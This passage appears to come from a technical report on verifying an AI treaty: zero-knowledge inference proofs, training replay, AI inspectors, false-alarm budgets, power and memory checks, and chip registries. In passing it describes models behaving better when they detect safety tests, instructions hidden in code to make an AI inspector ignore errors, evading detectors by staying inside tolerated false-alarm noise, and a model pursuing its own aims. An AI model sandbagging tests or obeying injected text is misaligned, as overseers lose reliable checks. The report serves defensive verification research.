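A zero-knowledge proof could make this room unnecessary. It is a piece of data that lets the verifier check that a computation was correct without seeing its private inputs. The prover could show that the weights that match a declared hash produce a recorded answer, without putting the weights on any of the verifier's machines.

Such proofs depend on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose a prover multiplies two grids of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and says that the result is C. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and test whether

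A × (B × r) = C × r.

This takes only 3 million multiplications. If even one number in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, because the prover had to commit to C before it knew r. Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication like this. Modern proof systems apply related checks to the whole model, combine them into one proof, and can add random numbers to hide the private data.

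Zero-knowledge proofs used to require too much computation to be practical for large models. One early system, ZKML, needed about an hour on 128 processor cores to produce a proof for a model with 81 million weights. In 2024, zkLLM proved a 2,048-token pass through a 13-billion-weight Llama model in 803 seconds on one GPU, or about 2.6 tokens a second.

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype it had promised to build. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that developers have their own reasons to want this technology, since it could show whether an insider had tampered with a deployed model. Anthropic also suggests that regulators could use it to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

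Anthropic's team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that one H100 proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary CPU can check it in 17 seconds with 24 threads or 21 seconds with one. Before the first proof, the prover spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, and that commitment is enough for about 16 million requests.

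Proving took roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with software reading a prompt, which is faster than writing an answer. Each accelerator in the example data centre writes 2,000 tokens a second, only about 18 times FlashProve's 110, although the models and chips are different.

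The operator of that data centre would need about 3.6 million H100s to prove every answer, and would use up each 39-minute commitment in 81 seconds. One H100, however, could prove a daily sample of 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens each in a little over eight hours. At that rate, the commitment would last nearly 14 years and the proofs would come to about 60 gigabytes a day. The resources needed for proving are therefore no longer a serious objection to a sample of that size.

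### What the proofs leave out

FlashProve cannot yet replace the auditing environment, partly because it accepts at most 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. The average answer in the example is twice that length on its own. FlashProve also works only for mixture-of-experts models, and it hides the model's weights but not its architecture. Whoever checks a proof needs the request and the answer. Customers already have their own, but a rival government should not see customers' requests and answers.

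For a treaty, the proof would therefore have to keep the text private and show that it matches the hash from the boundary. This may add little proving time. Solberg (2026) measured 2.8 microseconds to prove each 64-byte step of the hash function BLAKE3 in *Sable*, a competing proof system. If the boundary recorder used BLAKE3, proving the hash of a 400-kilobyte streamed answer would take about 0.02 seconds, plus one part of the proving time that Solberg has not yet measured.

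A more basic problem is that the proof covers a different version of the model. Commercial services use numbers with decimal places and round them constantly, but FlashProve and *Sable* work with whole numbers, so their developers convert the model to integer arithmetic before proving anything. The top-ranked token in FlashProve's integer model differed from that in the 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. At the lower rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token answers would match throughout. Ticong reports that none of 192 answers from ordinary inference matched the integer model's top-ranked token at every position.

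An operator can solve this by serving customers the integer model. Solberg does this, and his proofs cover every token of a reply, including the random choices. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text) 8.3 per cent higher than the original's. Integer versions of two other models scored less than two percentage points lower than the originals on a school-level mathematics test and a broad knowledge test. A developer that competes on quality might refuse even these losses. A verifier might also worry that the integer model would pass a safety test that the original would fail, so the two sides should test the version that customers use.

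| | FlashProve | *Sable* |
|---|---|---|
| Main test model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Time compared with inference | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 megabytes | About 110 to 500 megabytes |
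| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The last row matters most for secret models. Each *Sable* proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. At that rate, a verifier that asked for 3,200 proofs a day would have the full weights within a week.

Song rejects integer models and proposes proofs about the ordinary computation. The operator serves customers as usual and records intermediate results. Afterwards, it proves that randomly chosen pieces of the calculation were correct to within normal rounding error. The same sampling formula applies here to the pieces of a single answer. By default, the method guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong, so a provider could use another model to write 49 per cent of every answer with no guarantee of being caught. Lowering the threshold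 to 10 per cent raises the number of pieces to check from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. The largest model for which Song reports a complete proof time has 0.6 billion weights, and the proof took 450 seconds. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) also use sampling to avoid a full proof, which they say takes hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights.

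Mistakes in the software could undermine any of these systems. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound. They also wrote a slow verifier in Lean that accepts only statements covered by that proof. The fast verifier has no such guarantee, although it matched the slow one on every test. Infobae adds that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights, a risk that the prototype does not address. For the next few years, a treaty would probably have to rely on the auditing environment and use proofs as a second check on models that suit them.

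### Why training is harder to replay

A training step is harder to replay than an answer, which is small and self-contained. Each step starts from the weights that all the earlier steps produced and uses every chip in the run. If the 50,000 accelerators training model B take ten seconds per step and run for 100 days, they complete 864,000 steps. Repeating one step would then take 500,000 accelerator-seconds, compared with about one for an average answer. An auditing cluster of 256 accelerators would need 33 minutes for each step.

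The auditors also need the exact state of the model before the step. At eight bytes per weight, the state of a one-trillion-weight model takes up eight terabytes, so saving it after every step would require 6.9 million terabytes. As in Shavit's 2023 scheme, the prover could save only occasional snapshots. Saving one every hundred steps would require about 69,000 terabytes, but the auditors would then have to replay the hundred steps between two snapshots to check that the first leads to the second, which would take 256 accelerators about 54 hours.

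At that rate, the auditors could check about 44 of the run's 8,640 segments during the 100 days. They would have a 99 per cent chance of catching a prover that had lied about a tenth of the segments, but less than a 5 per cent chance if it had lied about only nine. Nine segments contain 900 steps, which may be enough to teach a model something the declaration leaves out, especially near the end of training.

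Rounding is also a bigger problem in training than in inference, because a small difference changes the weights and affects every later step, rather than just one answer. Researchers have repeated training exactly on three types of GPU by calculating with extra digits and recording which way borderline numbers had rounded. Their largest model had 117 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model. Zero-knowledge proofs are less developed for training than for inference, and those for training have mostly covered light fine-tuning.

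The auditors might need less computing if network taps captured random pieces of the gradients. They could then recalculate only the part of a training step that produced a captured piece, although they would still need the weights and training examples used in that step. Cankaya expects verification of training to take longer than verification of inference. In the meantime, he would rely on auditing models after they are trained.

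## Judging compliance and interpreting a mismatch

Even if replay confirms that model A wrote a recorded answer, as the operator declared, the answer may still break the rule. A customer might be using an approved model to plan a cyberattack, or the two governments might never have approved model A. Subgoal 1B covers how to decide whether a genuine record shows compliance.

### Rules that software can settle

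If only listed models may answer customers, the auditing environment hashes the weights it used for the replay and checks whether that hash is on the list. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls this check unambiguous, but says that judgement is needed to decide whether to add a new model to the list and whether an answer is evidence of a forbidden use. Many rules need both unambiguous checks and judgement. The table uses examples from that draft and from Baker and colleagues.

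| Rule | What software can settle | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Only listed models may answer customers | Whether the hash of the weights is on the list | Whether a new model belongs on the list |
| No training run above a set size | The number of operations, from the model's architecture and training data | Nothing, if the rule defines what counts |
| The operator must filter out dangerous requests | Whether the declared filter ran | Whether the filter works well enough |
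| Models must reason in text that people can read | Whether the model writes out its reasoning | Whether that text reflects how it reached the answer |
| Nobody may use AI for covert influence campaigns | Very little | Whether an exchange served such a campaign |

Approving a new model is a rare decision, so people can spend weeks on it. However, Baker and colleagues note that current tests measure both risks and safeguards imperfectly, and that even a perfect set would be useless if auditors couldn't run it confidentially. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. A model could similarly behave better when it detects a safety test. Auditors with access to the boundary record could mix some real customer requests into the tests, although these might not reveal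 the most dangerous abilities.

Confidential checking is hard even for organisations that cooperate. An AI-written newsletter, MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), describes a pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite involving the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that Brundage directs. The pilot relied on attestation, in which hardware signs a statement of what software is running. Outsiders could not inspect all the code because some of it was proprietary to Google, and Google's own services signed and checked the statements. The extra computing was under 5 per cent by Nvidia's measurements, and the main expense was the legal agreements and code review. The institute accepted these conditions, but a rival government would be unlikely to let Google vouch for itself.

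### AI inspectors

*A system overview* predicts that auditors checking for forbidden uses will screen millions of workloads a day, even if they sample sparsely. People could not read that much, and neither government would want its rival's staff reading its workloads. Lawfare points out that human inspectors remember what they see, while programmers can write software that keeps only the result. Internet platforms have screened content automatically for decades, but simple keyword matching often misses the purpose of a text. For example, a request for 500 versions of a political message looks much the same whether it comes from an advertising agency or an intelligence service.

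Several groups therefore propose using a language model as the inspector. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), an AI system would review a laboratory's code and report only findings relevant to the agreement, such as that a program contains a new training algorithm. According to the paper, this could fail if someone tricks the reviewer, or if the reviewer sabotages the check or is bad at the job. *Auditor in a box* demonstrates a related scheme, in which an open-source model inside a sealed part of a computer carries out commands that both parties have agreed on.

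*A system overview* describes an inspector that Hausenloy and Li built by adding software around Anthropic's model Claude. The inspector reads a record of a job's power draw, memory use, temperature, clock speeds and how busy the chips were. It then returns a verdict, its confidence and the supporting readings. In their demonstration, it judged whether a job was training or inference and how large the model was. The draft gives no accuracy figures. The demonstration also covers an easier task than a treaty might require, because an experimenter knows whether a job was training but may never know what a customer intended.

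Anthropic uses a system called Clio to study how customers use Claude. Staff see only general summaries, and the system has found coordinated misuse. But Anthropic has chosen not to let Clio's findings trigger automatic penalties, even though the company has its own records and could investigate any case.

### The Agentic Witnessing tests

The most detailed published results come from Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, which tests whether an AI auditor can answer questions about private computer code. The owner first hashes every file. The auditor then reads the files inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. Outside, the verifier's own AI agent breaks a broad question into simple ones and sends them in. The auditor can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a filter blocks anything else. A choice among four replies carries two bits, so a session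 of 40 questions reveals at most

40 × log₂(4) = 80 bits.

This is too little to reveal a 256-bit encryption key, but four sessions would be enough, so the limit has to cover all of a verifier's sessions together. The owner could also ask to approve each question in advance.

Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science projects, asking five broad questions about each. The audits took 20 to 85 minutes each. The first two questions were whether the code did what the project's paper described, and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. The system answered yes to 37 of these 42 questions, and the other five answers seemed correct when a person checked them. When Rowstron then gave the verifier's agent the wrong paper for each project, it answered no to all 42.

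The other three questions were whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. The wrong paper should not have affected these answers, because the code had not changed. Yet 18 of the 63 answers changed, including 8 of the 21 on cryptography, where correctness is largely a matter of fact. Rowstron describes the changed answers as the borderline cases and advises people to read the full explanation instead of relying on one word.

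As another check, Rowstron gave a coding tool full access to the files. It disagreed with 11 of the original 105 answers, all on the last three questions. In one case it found no sign of the insecure home-made cryptography that the auditor had reported. The tool and the auditor both used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the comparison may also have missed mistakes that both made.

The system is therefore promising for clear factual questions and unreliable for finer judgements. It was also a prototype in which Rowstron only emulated the sealed environment, and the auditor sent what it read to Google's model over the internet. *A system overview* proposes running similar software in the auditing environment, where all the machines have to agree, but inspectors whose answers vary from run to run would often disagree. The two sides could run the same inspector with exactly reproducible arithmetic,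 but then every machine would make the same mistakes. Scher and Thiergart think an AI system that both sides trusted to run evaluations would be very useful but depends on favourable progress in AI.

A prover could also hide instructions in the material the inspector reads, such as a code comment telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron's system does not prevent this, but the trick leaves permanent evidence, because the owner fixes the files' hashes before the audit and both sides sign the record of what the auditor read. A boundary record would have the same advantage for as long as the prover keeps the text. Auditors could screen old traffic again with better software, so a cheating prover would have to guess which tricks the later software would still miss.

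### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate inspector raises mostly false alarms when violations are very rare. The following example is illustrative because none of these demonstrations measured error rates for this task.

Suppose an inspector reads 10,000 randomly chosen requests a day from the example data centre. It detects every forbidden request, but also raises an alarm for 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. One request in a million is forbidden, or about 17,000 of the site's 17 billion a day. On average, the daily sample then produces

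- 10,000 × 0.000001 = 0.01 true alarms;
- 10,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10 false alarms.

Over 100 days, the verifier would receive about 1,000 false alarms and one true alarm. The table shows how quickly the same inspector becomes more useful as violations become more common.

| Share of requests that are forbidden | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
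| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1% |

A second inspector could check the alarms. If its errors were independent of the first one's, false alarms would fall to one every 100 days. But the same requests, such as a security researcher's questions about how an attack works, would probably mislead both. If the second inspector dismissed only nine in ten false alarms, one a day would remain, which is still 100 for every true alarm.

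Investigators would learn more by looking at other requests from the same account, because a real campaign should leave many related exchanges. The random sample would rarely include two of them, so the agreement would have to let auditors request more. By contrast, a hash check against the list of approved models practically never rejects an approved model, so a single failure is worth investigating.

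### Cheating, a fault or a software error

An inspector's alarm comes with text that the auditing machines can reread, but a failed replay may provide only two outputs that differ. *A system overview* uses the term "attribution problem" for the difficulty of finding the cause. The cause may be a forbidden model, a faulty chip, a wrong log entry or a mistake in the auditing software. The draft cites the mistaken assessment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating a dispute based on ambiguous technical evidence.

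The draft recommends testing the whole system before an agreement depends on it, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. It does not specify the stages of the investigation that would follow a mismatch, but the way replay works suggests an order:

1. The auditors repeat the replay. If the mismatch disappears, their own machines were probably at fault.
2. The prover gets one chance to correct its technical record, for example the batch size, and the auditors try again.
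3. The auditors replay other answers from the same accelerator, and from other accelerators with the same software. A damaged chip should cause mismatches on one machine, and a software error on many. A hidden model's answers are more likely to follow particular customers or times of day.
4. Inspectors examine the machine and question the staff.

A guilty prover would want to stop before the last stage. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can make refusal itself a violation, or treat it as a sign of a more serious one, as nuclear inspectors do. The verifier would then have to prove only that the prover refused an agreed step, not what caused the mismatch. Baker and colleagues also separate finding a violation from punishing it. The IAEA refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council, and those governments decide what to do.

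Two rival governments might have no such agency. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements. In 58 of the 61 mechanisms from bilateral agreements, the parties inspected each other. In multilateral agreements, a treaty body or an outside organisation carried out the verification in almost half the cases. Under a bilateral AI treaty, the government deciding whether a mismatch was innocent would probably be the one with the most reason to suspect its rival.

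In the comments on *A system overview*, one reader describes a case in which neither government is to blame, because the prover is honest but its model pursues aims of its own through permitted channels. The hashes would match and the replay would succeed, because the declared model did write the answers. The threat of punishment might not deter such a model. Of the methods described so far, only screening the content has much chance of detecting such behaviour.

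### Hiding among tolerated errors

Critics in the same discussion doubt that inspectors of this kind can deter cheating, because random checks deter a covert cheat only if an alarm means cheating. If false alarms occur every day, one critic writes, a cheat can "sit inside the noise band" while the verifier gets used to dismissing alarms. The critic adds that diplomacy cannot solve this, because the detector's false-alarm rate limits what any later investigation can establish.

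A prover could hide many forbidden requests from the illustrative inspector. Suppose the two sides investigate only when there are more than 20 alarms in a day. If false alarms are independent and average ten a day, they would trigger an investigation about once in 630 days. A prover whose forbidden requests added an average of one alarm a day would have a 13 per cent chance of triggering an investigation within a month. Since the sample covers one request in 1.7 million, that prover could be handling 1.7 million forbidden requests a day.

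The parties could agree on an error budget, as *A system overview* proposes for equipment faults. The limit of 20 alarms works in a similar way. A lower limit leaves less room for cheating but leads to more investigations of honest provers. With a limit of 15, an honest prover would face an investigation about every 20 days.

The two sides could also keep a running total of alarms. Over a year, the cheat's extra alarm a day would raise the expected total from 3,650 to 4,015. A total of that size usually varies by only about 60 by chance, so the difference would stand out. But the verifier would have to know the normal rate to within a few per cent, and that rate would change whenever customers found new uses for the model or engineers updated the inspector. A prover could also raise the rate on purpose by encouraging harmless requests that set off alarms. The two sides would therefore have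 to measure the normal rate carefully in the tests before an agreement, and repeat those tests.

Another reader replies to the draft that a verdict need not prove anything, because a result such as "potentially training" can be a reason to inspect. This works where the next step takes little effort and discloses little. Auditing machines could easily re-examine all ten alarms a day, so the limit of 20 would apply only to the cases they could not resolve. But sending people into a rival's data centre ten times a day would be impossible.

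### Three inspections or seven

How many unresolved cases to tolerate is a political decision, as Daley argues in War on the Rocks (August 2026) with an example from nuclear arms control. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismograph readings did not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two governments negotiated over visits to suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, but Daley notes that neither figure came from a technical expert. Each visit would have given some assurance, but also an opportunity to spy.

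A made-up example shows why no expert could have supplied one. Suppose that seismographs detected 50 suspicious tremors a year, that one was a secret test, and that inspectors visited sites at random. They would have a 6 per cent chance of finding the test with three visits and a 14 per cent chance with seven. To deter the test, the harm to Moscow from exposure would have to be about 17 times the value of the test with three visits, but only about 7 times with seven. A government that thought the harm would be ten times the value would accept seven visits and reject three. Seismologists can estimate the number of tremors, but they have no special knowledge of how much exposure would harm Moscow or how much it valued a test.

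The gap between three and seven was one obstacle, but the two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

### Whether better monitoring can worsen a dispute

Daley also argues that improving one part of AI verification can make another worse. Stronger assurance may expose more secrets, but protecting those secrets leaves uncertainty, which domestic opponents of an agreement can use to demand more assurance. AI adds to the problem because software that detects a violation can also infer other things from the same data. A series of routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could reanalyse stored reports years later with better software.

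In the illustrative example, how much the prover must disclose depends on which part of the verification improves. If the inspector read 100,000 requests a day to catch smaller violations, false alarms would rise from 10 to 100 a day, and investigators would need to see more of the prover's records, as Daley predicts. If engineers instead cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent and kept the sample at 10,000, false alarms would fall to one a day. The verifier would have better evidence and the prover would disclose less. Daley's claim therefore holds for some improvements but not all.

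One earlier inspection scheme avoided much of the problem. *If you can't trust, then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors checked shipments in Utah. Inspectors had no reason to examine smaller containers, because a banned missile could not fit in them. Daley wants AI monitoring to have a similar property, "filterability", which means that inspectors could separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side could confirm what they had collected and kept. Daley considers it unproven that this would work against a state.

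Checking a hash against a list of approved models tells the verifier little except whether the model was on the list. Judging whether someone used the model for a forbidden purpose reveals much more, because the inspector has to read the whole exchange. The rate at which hashes arrive also reveals how busy the site is and when it breaks down, because each hash covers a fixed number of packets. The prover could hide this by sending filler when traffic is low.

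AI Frontiers, which favours human inspectors, would dispute how much any of this matters, because it sees political will as the main obstacle to a slowdown. Daley's argument also assumes that both governments want an agreement, and Daley accepts that verification cannot make them want one. If they will accept only limited exposure, they could follow the example of the 1963 test ban treaty and leave out what they cannot agree to inspect. Such an agreement might cover which models may run but not what people use them for.

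## Accounting for computing that the boundary does not show

An inspector in the auditing environment can only judge work that crossed a recorder. A prover that wants to break the rule unnoticed could do the work inside a monitored site and send almost nothing out, or do it at a site the verifier doesn't know about. To catch undeclared work at a known site (subgoal 2A), the verifier has to account for what all the chips there were doing. Finding hidden sites (2B) requires other evidence, most of it from outside any data centre.

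### Valuable work with very little output

Suppose the operator of the example data centre uses 20,000 accelerators, a tenth of the site, for its own research. A model proposes changes to a training method, writes the code, runs small experiments and reads the results. At 2,000 tokens a second each, the accelerators can generate about 3.5 trillion tokens a day, all of which can stay in the building. The researchers may mainly want to know which of 1,000 proposed changes worked best, and ten bits are enough to identify it, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

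The boundary defences are meant to stop transfers the size of a whole model. Even the kilobit a day that could leak through interrupted answers would be enough to send this result a hundred times. The operator may not need to send it out at all if it trains its next model in the same building.

An agreement can cover such work. One of the sample rules in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* requires approval even for models that a company uses only internally. But if a company broke that rule, the main sign at the boundary would be that the site sent out fewer answers than its chips could have produced.

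### From missing answers to accelerator-hours

Compute accounting turns that shortfall into a quantity. The verifier works out how much computing the known chips could have done, subtracts the declared work that replay has confirmed, and asks the operator to explain the remainder. The example data centre has

200,000 × 24 = 4.8 million accelerator-hours a day.

If confirmed work accounts for 90 per cent of 4.8 million accelerator-hours a day, the other 480,000 are unexplained. That is equivalent to 20,000 accelerators running all day. At the speed Lucid Computing assumes for recent GPUs, those accelerators could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days if they worked together perfectly.

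Much of the remainder may be idle time. The company's workload log would list the idle hours, but the verifier needs evidence that doesn't come from the company. Switching off idle racks would help, because an outside meter can confirm that a rack has no power.

The harder step is to convert declared work into hours. According to Baker and colleagues, chips achieve anything from under 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their peak speed, depending on the work, the hardware and the skill of the engineers. They describe three ways to do the accounting:

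- The verifier assumes that declared jobs ran efficiently, and credits each one with the hours it would have taken on well-run chips.
- It estimates the total number of operations from measurements such as power draw, and compares this with the operations that the declared jobs needed.
- It credits only those hours in which the power draw or network traffic looked like a job that replay had confirmed.

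The verifier's assumption about efficiency can be too low or too high. A training job that occupies 50,000 accelerators at 40 per cent of peak speed would need only 40,000 at 50 per cent. If the verifier assumes 40 per cent and the operator's engineers have secretly reached 50, the operator has 10,000 accelerators free for other work, or 240,000 accelerator-hours a day. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent and an honest operator manages only 40, the operator cannot account for the same 240,000 hours a day. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the operator reach the assumed efficiency, but this would mean giving technology to a rival.

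Operations are harder to account for in training than in inference. During training, chips often repeat calculations because that is quicker than fetching the stored results, so they do more operations than the job strictly needs. A prover could claim that secret work was repetition of this kind. Inference normally involves no such repetition.

Even a complete account of accelerator-hours can miss an undeclared job that shares a chip with a declared one. An accelerator generating tokens spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and a second job can use the arithmetic circuits in the meantime. Every hour would still have a genuine declared job, so to find the second job the verifier has to measure what the chip is physically doing.

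### How much computing a power meter can rule out

A meter on the supply cable is attractive because the operator's software cannot change its reading. Every operation uses energy, so total energy limits total work, but the limit is loose because the energy per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on Nvidia's A100, depending mainly on the number format and partly on the numbers themselves. The same energy reading can therefore come from a small amount of energy-intensive arithmetic or a large amount of low-energy arithmetic.

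They derive the largest amount of hidden work that a meter cannot exclude, as a share of what the chip could do in the declared number format. It is the smaller of two limits. One is the energy that hidden work could use while the total still looked honest, and the other is the time that declared work leaves free. Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that declared work uses. Declared operations in a 16-bit format cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, and a hidden operation could cost as little as 0.51. The limits are then

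energy: h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26,

time: (1 − h) × 2.

The 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the power the chip draws before it does any work. The factor of 2 is included because hidden work could use a format that runs twice as fast. The worst case is at h = 0.42, where the two limits meet at about 1.16. A verifier with only a meter and a confirmed number format therefore could not rule out hidden work larger than the chip's whole capacity in the declared format.

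A real cheat might not reach this theoretical ceiling. When Kimpson and colleagues tried on real hardware to match the energy use of an honest run, they hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity. The ceiling also falls as the verifier learns more. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier can establish | Hidden work it cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% of capacity |
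| The energy cost of the declared work, from replay at a known clock speed | 34% |
| That hidden work would cost at least as much per operation as two measured pieces of a real language model | 7.1% |
| That the chip was warm and loaded throughout | 5.9% |

The second row needs a trustworthy reading of the prover's clock speed, which no verifier can get today. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that without this reading, the ceiling is about 100 per cent even after replay. The third row is an assumption about what a cheat would want to compute, and the meter cannot confirm it.

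The measurements also come from single chips of one model, read through the chip's own energy counter, and the paper gives no limit for a whole facility. If the percentages applied to the example data centre, 34 per cent would equal 68,000 accelerators and 5.9 per cent would equal 11,800. Even the lower figure is more than the 5,000 that the verifier would have to notice under Baker and colleagues' halved threshold. Total energy is therefore useful for checking the accounts, but too weak to replace them.

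### Recognising work by its power pattern

A meter that takes frequent readings can also show how power changes from moment to moment. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200. Software fitted to readings from the declared states (processing prompts, writing tokens and sitting idle), with no examples of training, flagged anything that did not match. When Kimpson interleaved 188 short bursts of training with declared inference, the software detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

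The result depends on a clean reference recording. When Kimpson left a declared state out of the reference, the monitor raised an alarm nearly all the time the chip was in that state, a failure the verifier would at least notice. Training mixed into the reference was more dangerous, because the monitor then raised no alarm during hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording, repeat it on several days, and later test the monitor with known training that closely resembles the declared work.

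Scaling up would be difficult. The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million weights, while a commercial service runs many models under changing loads and would have to record them all. There would also be too many false alarms for auditors to investigate one by one, since one every 8.8 hours on each of 200,000 accelerators comes to about 545,000 a day. Auditors could instead look for alarms from neighbouring chips that occur together.

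A meter can detect large training runs from further away by the regular rhythm of their power use. Roughly once a second, all the chips calculate and then exchange gradients, which makes the whole cluster's power rise and fall. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a facility's power supply and wrote software to follow this rhythm as it drifted. With at least two readings a second, the software detected 96 per cent or more of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

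Most of the eight disguises they tested hid very little. The most successful one went undetected through a full day of monitoring in 13 per cent of runs, but in a small training experiment it needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. At that rate, a cheat using 20,000 spare accelerators would get only as much training done as about 10,400 could do without the disguise.

These figures come from modelled power, not measurements from a real data centre, and training made up at least a fifth of the load in every test. A secret run on a tenth of the example site would be a smaller share. The 50,000 accelerators that the operator openly uses for training would also have their own rhythm. The verifier would do better to meter the inference pods separately, where no such rhythm should appear. Other repetitive work can produce a similar pattern, so a detection would not prove that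 the chips were training.

Neither experiment tested secret inference. The power draw of an undeclared model doing research would lack the rhythm of training and might closely resemble that of the declared model. Power patterns are therefore better evidence against hidden training than against the automated research described above.

### Filling memory so that nothing else fits

A model has to be in memory before a chip can run it efficiently. The verifier can use this to test a claim that a machine is idle. It fills the machine's memory with random data, then asks at unpredictable times for the data at random positions and requires an answer within a deadline. Random data cannot be compressed, so the prover can make room for a model only by deleting some of it or moving it elsewhere. If a tenth is gone, each question has a one in ten chance of hitting a gap, and 44 questions would find one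 with a probability of

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 99 per cent.

The deadline matters because the prover could fetch the missing data from another machine. Suppose a question requires a calculation over one gigabyte, and the link to the other machine carries 50 gigabytes a second. Fetching the data would add 20 milliseconds, which a nearby probe should be able to measure.

The operator of the example data centre could offer this test for the 20,000 accelerators it says are idle. It would have to reload a model before using them again, so the test suits machines that are idle for hours better than machines waiting for the next request. On a busy machine, the verifier could instead ask for random pieces of the weights the operator claims to have loaded.

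Filling memory also erases whatever was there. A secret training run has to keep its weights for weeks, so regular wiping would destroy them unless the prover stored them elsewhere. The verifier would have to disconnect the pod being wiped or time its answers precisely, because otherwise the prover could move the weights to a neighbouring pod. *A system overview* estimates that wiping a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and that wiping its solid-state drives would take hours. If wiping the working memory took each pod out of service for half an hour a week, the example data centre would lose about 0.3 per cent of its capacity, equivalent to 600 accelerators.

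Engineers have tested only parts of this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that stores random data in a GPU's memory and sends challenges at random moments within two-minute periods. Each challenge includes a fresh random number, so the GPU cannot prepare its answer in advance. Monfared and colleagues also gave a GPU hash puzzles to solve while it ran a language model. The puzzles took longer than on an otherwise idle GPU, and longest with the larger of two models. They call such measurements heuristic indicators of use, not proofs.

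*A system overview* describes Amodo's experiments on wiping memory as early-stage. The draft identifies no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's. Earlier methods mostly placed the probe very close to the memory. In one case, researchers preferred a SIM card inside the device because timings over a network varied too much. A treaty might therefore need a probe for every server or closely connected group of servers. The draft treats memory challenges as an optional addition to network taps.

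### Counting chips to find hidden sites

None of these measurements helps at a site without sensors. Scher and Thiergart argue that a verifier should look for missing chips before it looks for secret buildings. They point out that over 80 per cent of the electricity data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so a search for buildings would mostly find the wrong ones, including some that handle government secrets. Advanced AI chips, however, came from fewer than 20 factories.

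A chip registry would start with a count of existing chips, based on declarations and inspections. Inspectors at the factories would add each new chip to the list, and cameras or repeat visits would confirm that chips stayed where their owners said they were. The registry could then show how many were missing:

chips made − chips at declared sites − chips destroyed = chips unaccounted for.

Even a small percentage error in such a count would leave many chips missing. Cankaya's figure for the world's AI chips was equivalent to 15 million H100s. If the registry lost track of 1 per cent, 150,000 would be missing, enough for thirty secret clusters of 5,000. To be sure that fewer than 5,000 were missing worldwide, the registry would have to account for 99.97 per cent. New chips are easier to track than those that companies sold, resold or scrapped before the registry began.

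Chips could also report their own location. Each would answer signals from servers at known places, and the delay would show the chip's maximum distance from each server. If a reply arrives one millisecond after the server sends its signal, the chip must be within 150 kilometres, because nothing travels faster than light. The chip proves its identity with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. They expect the chips would first need better protection against tampering.

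### Power, satellites and trade records

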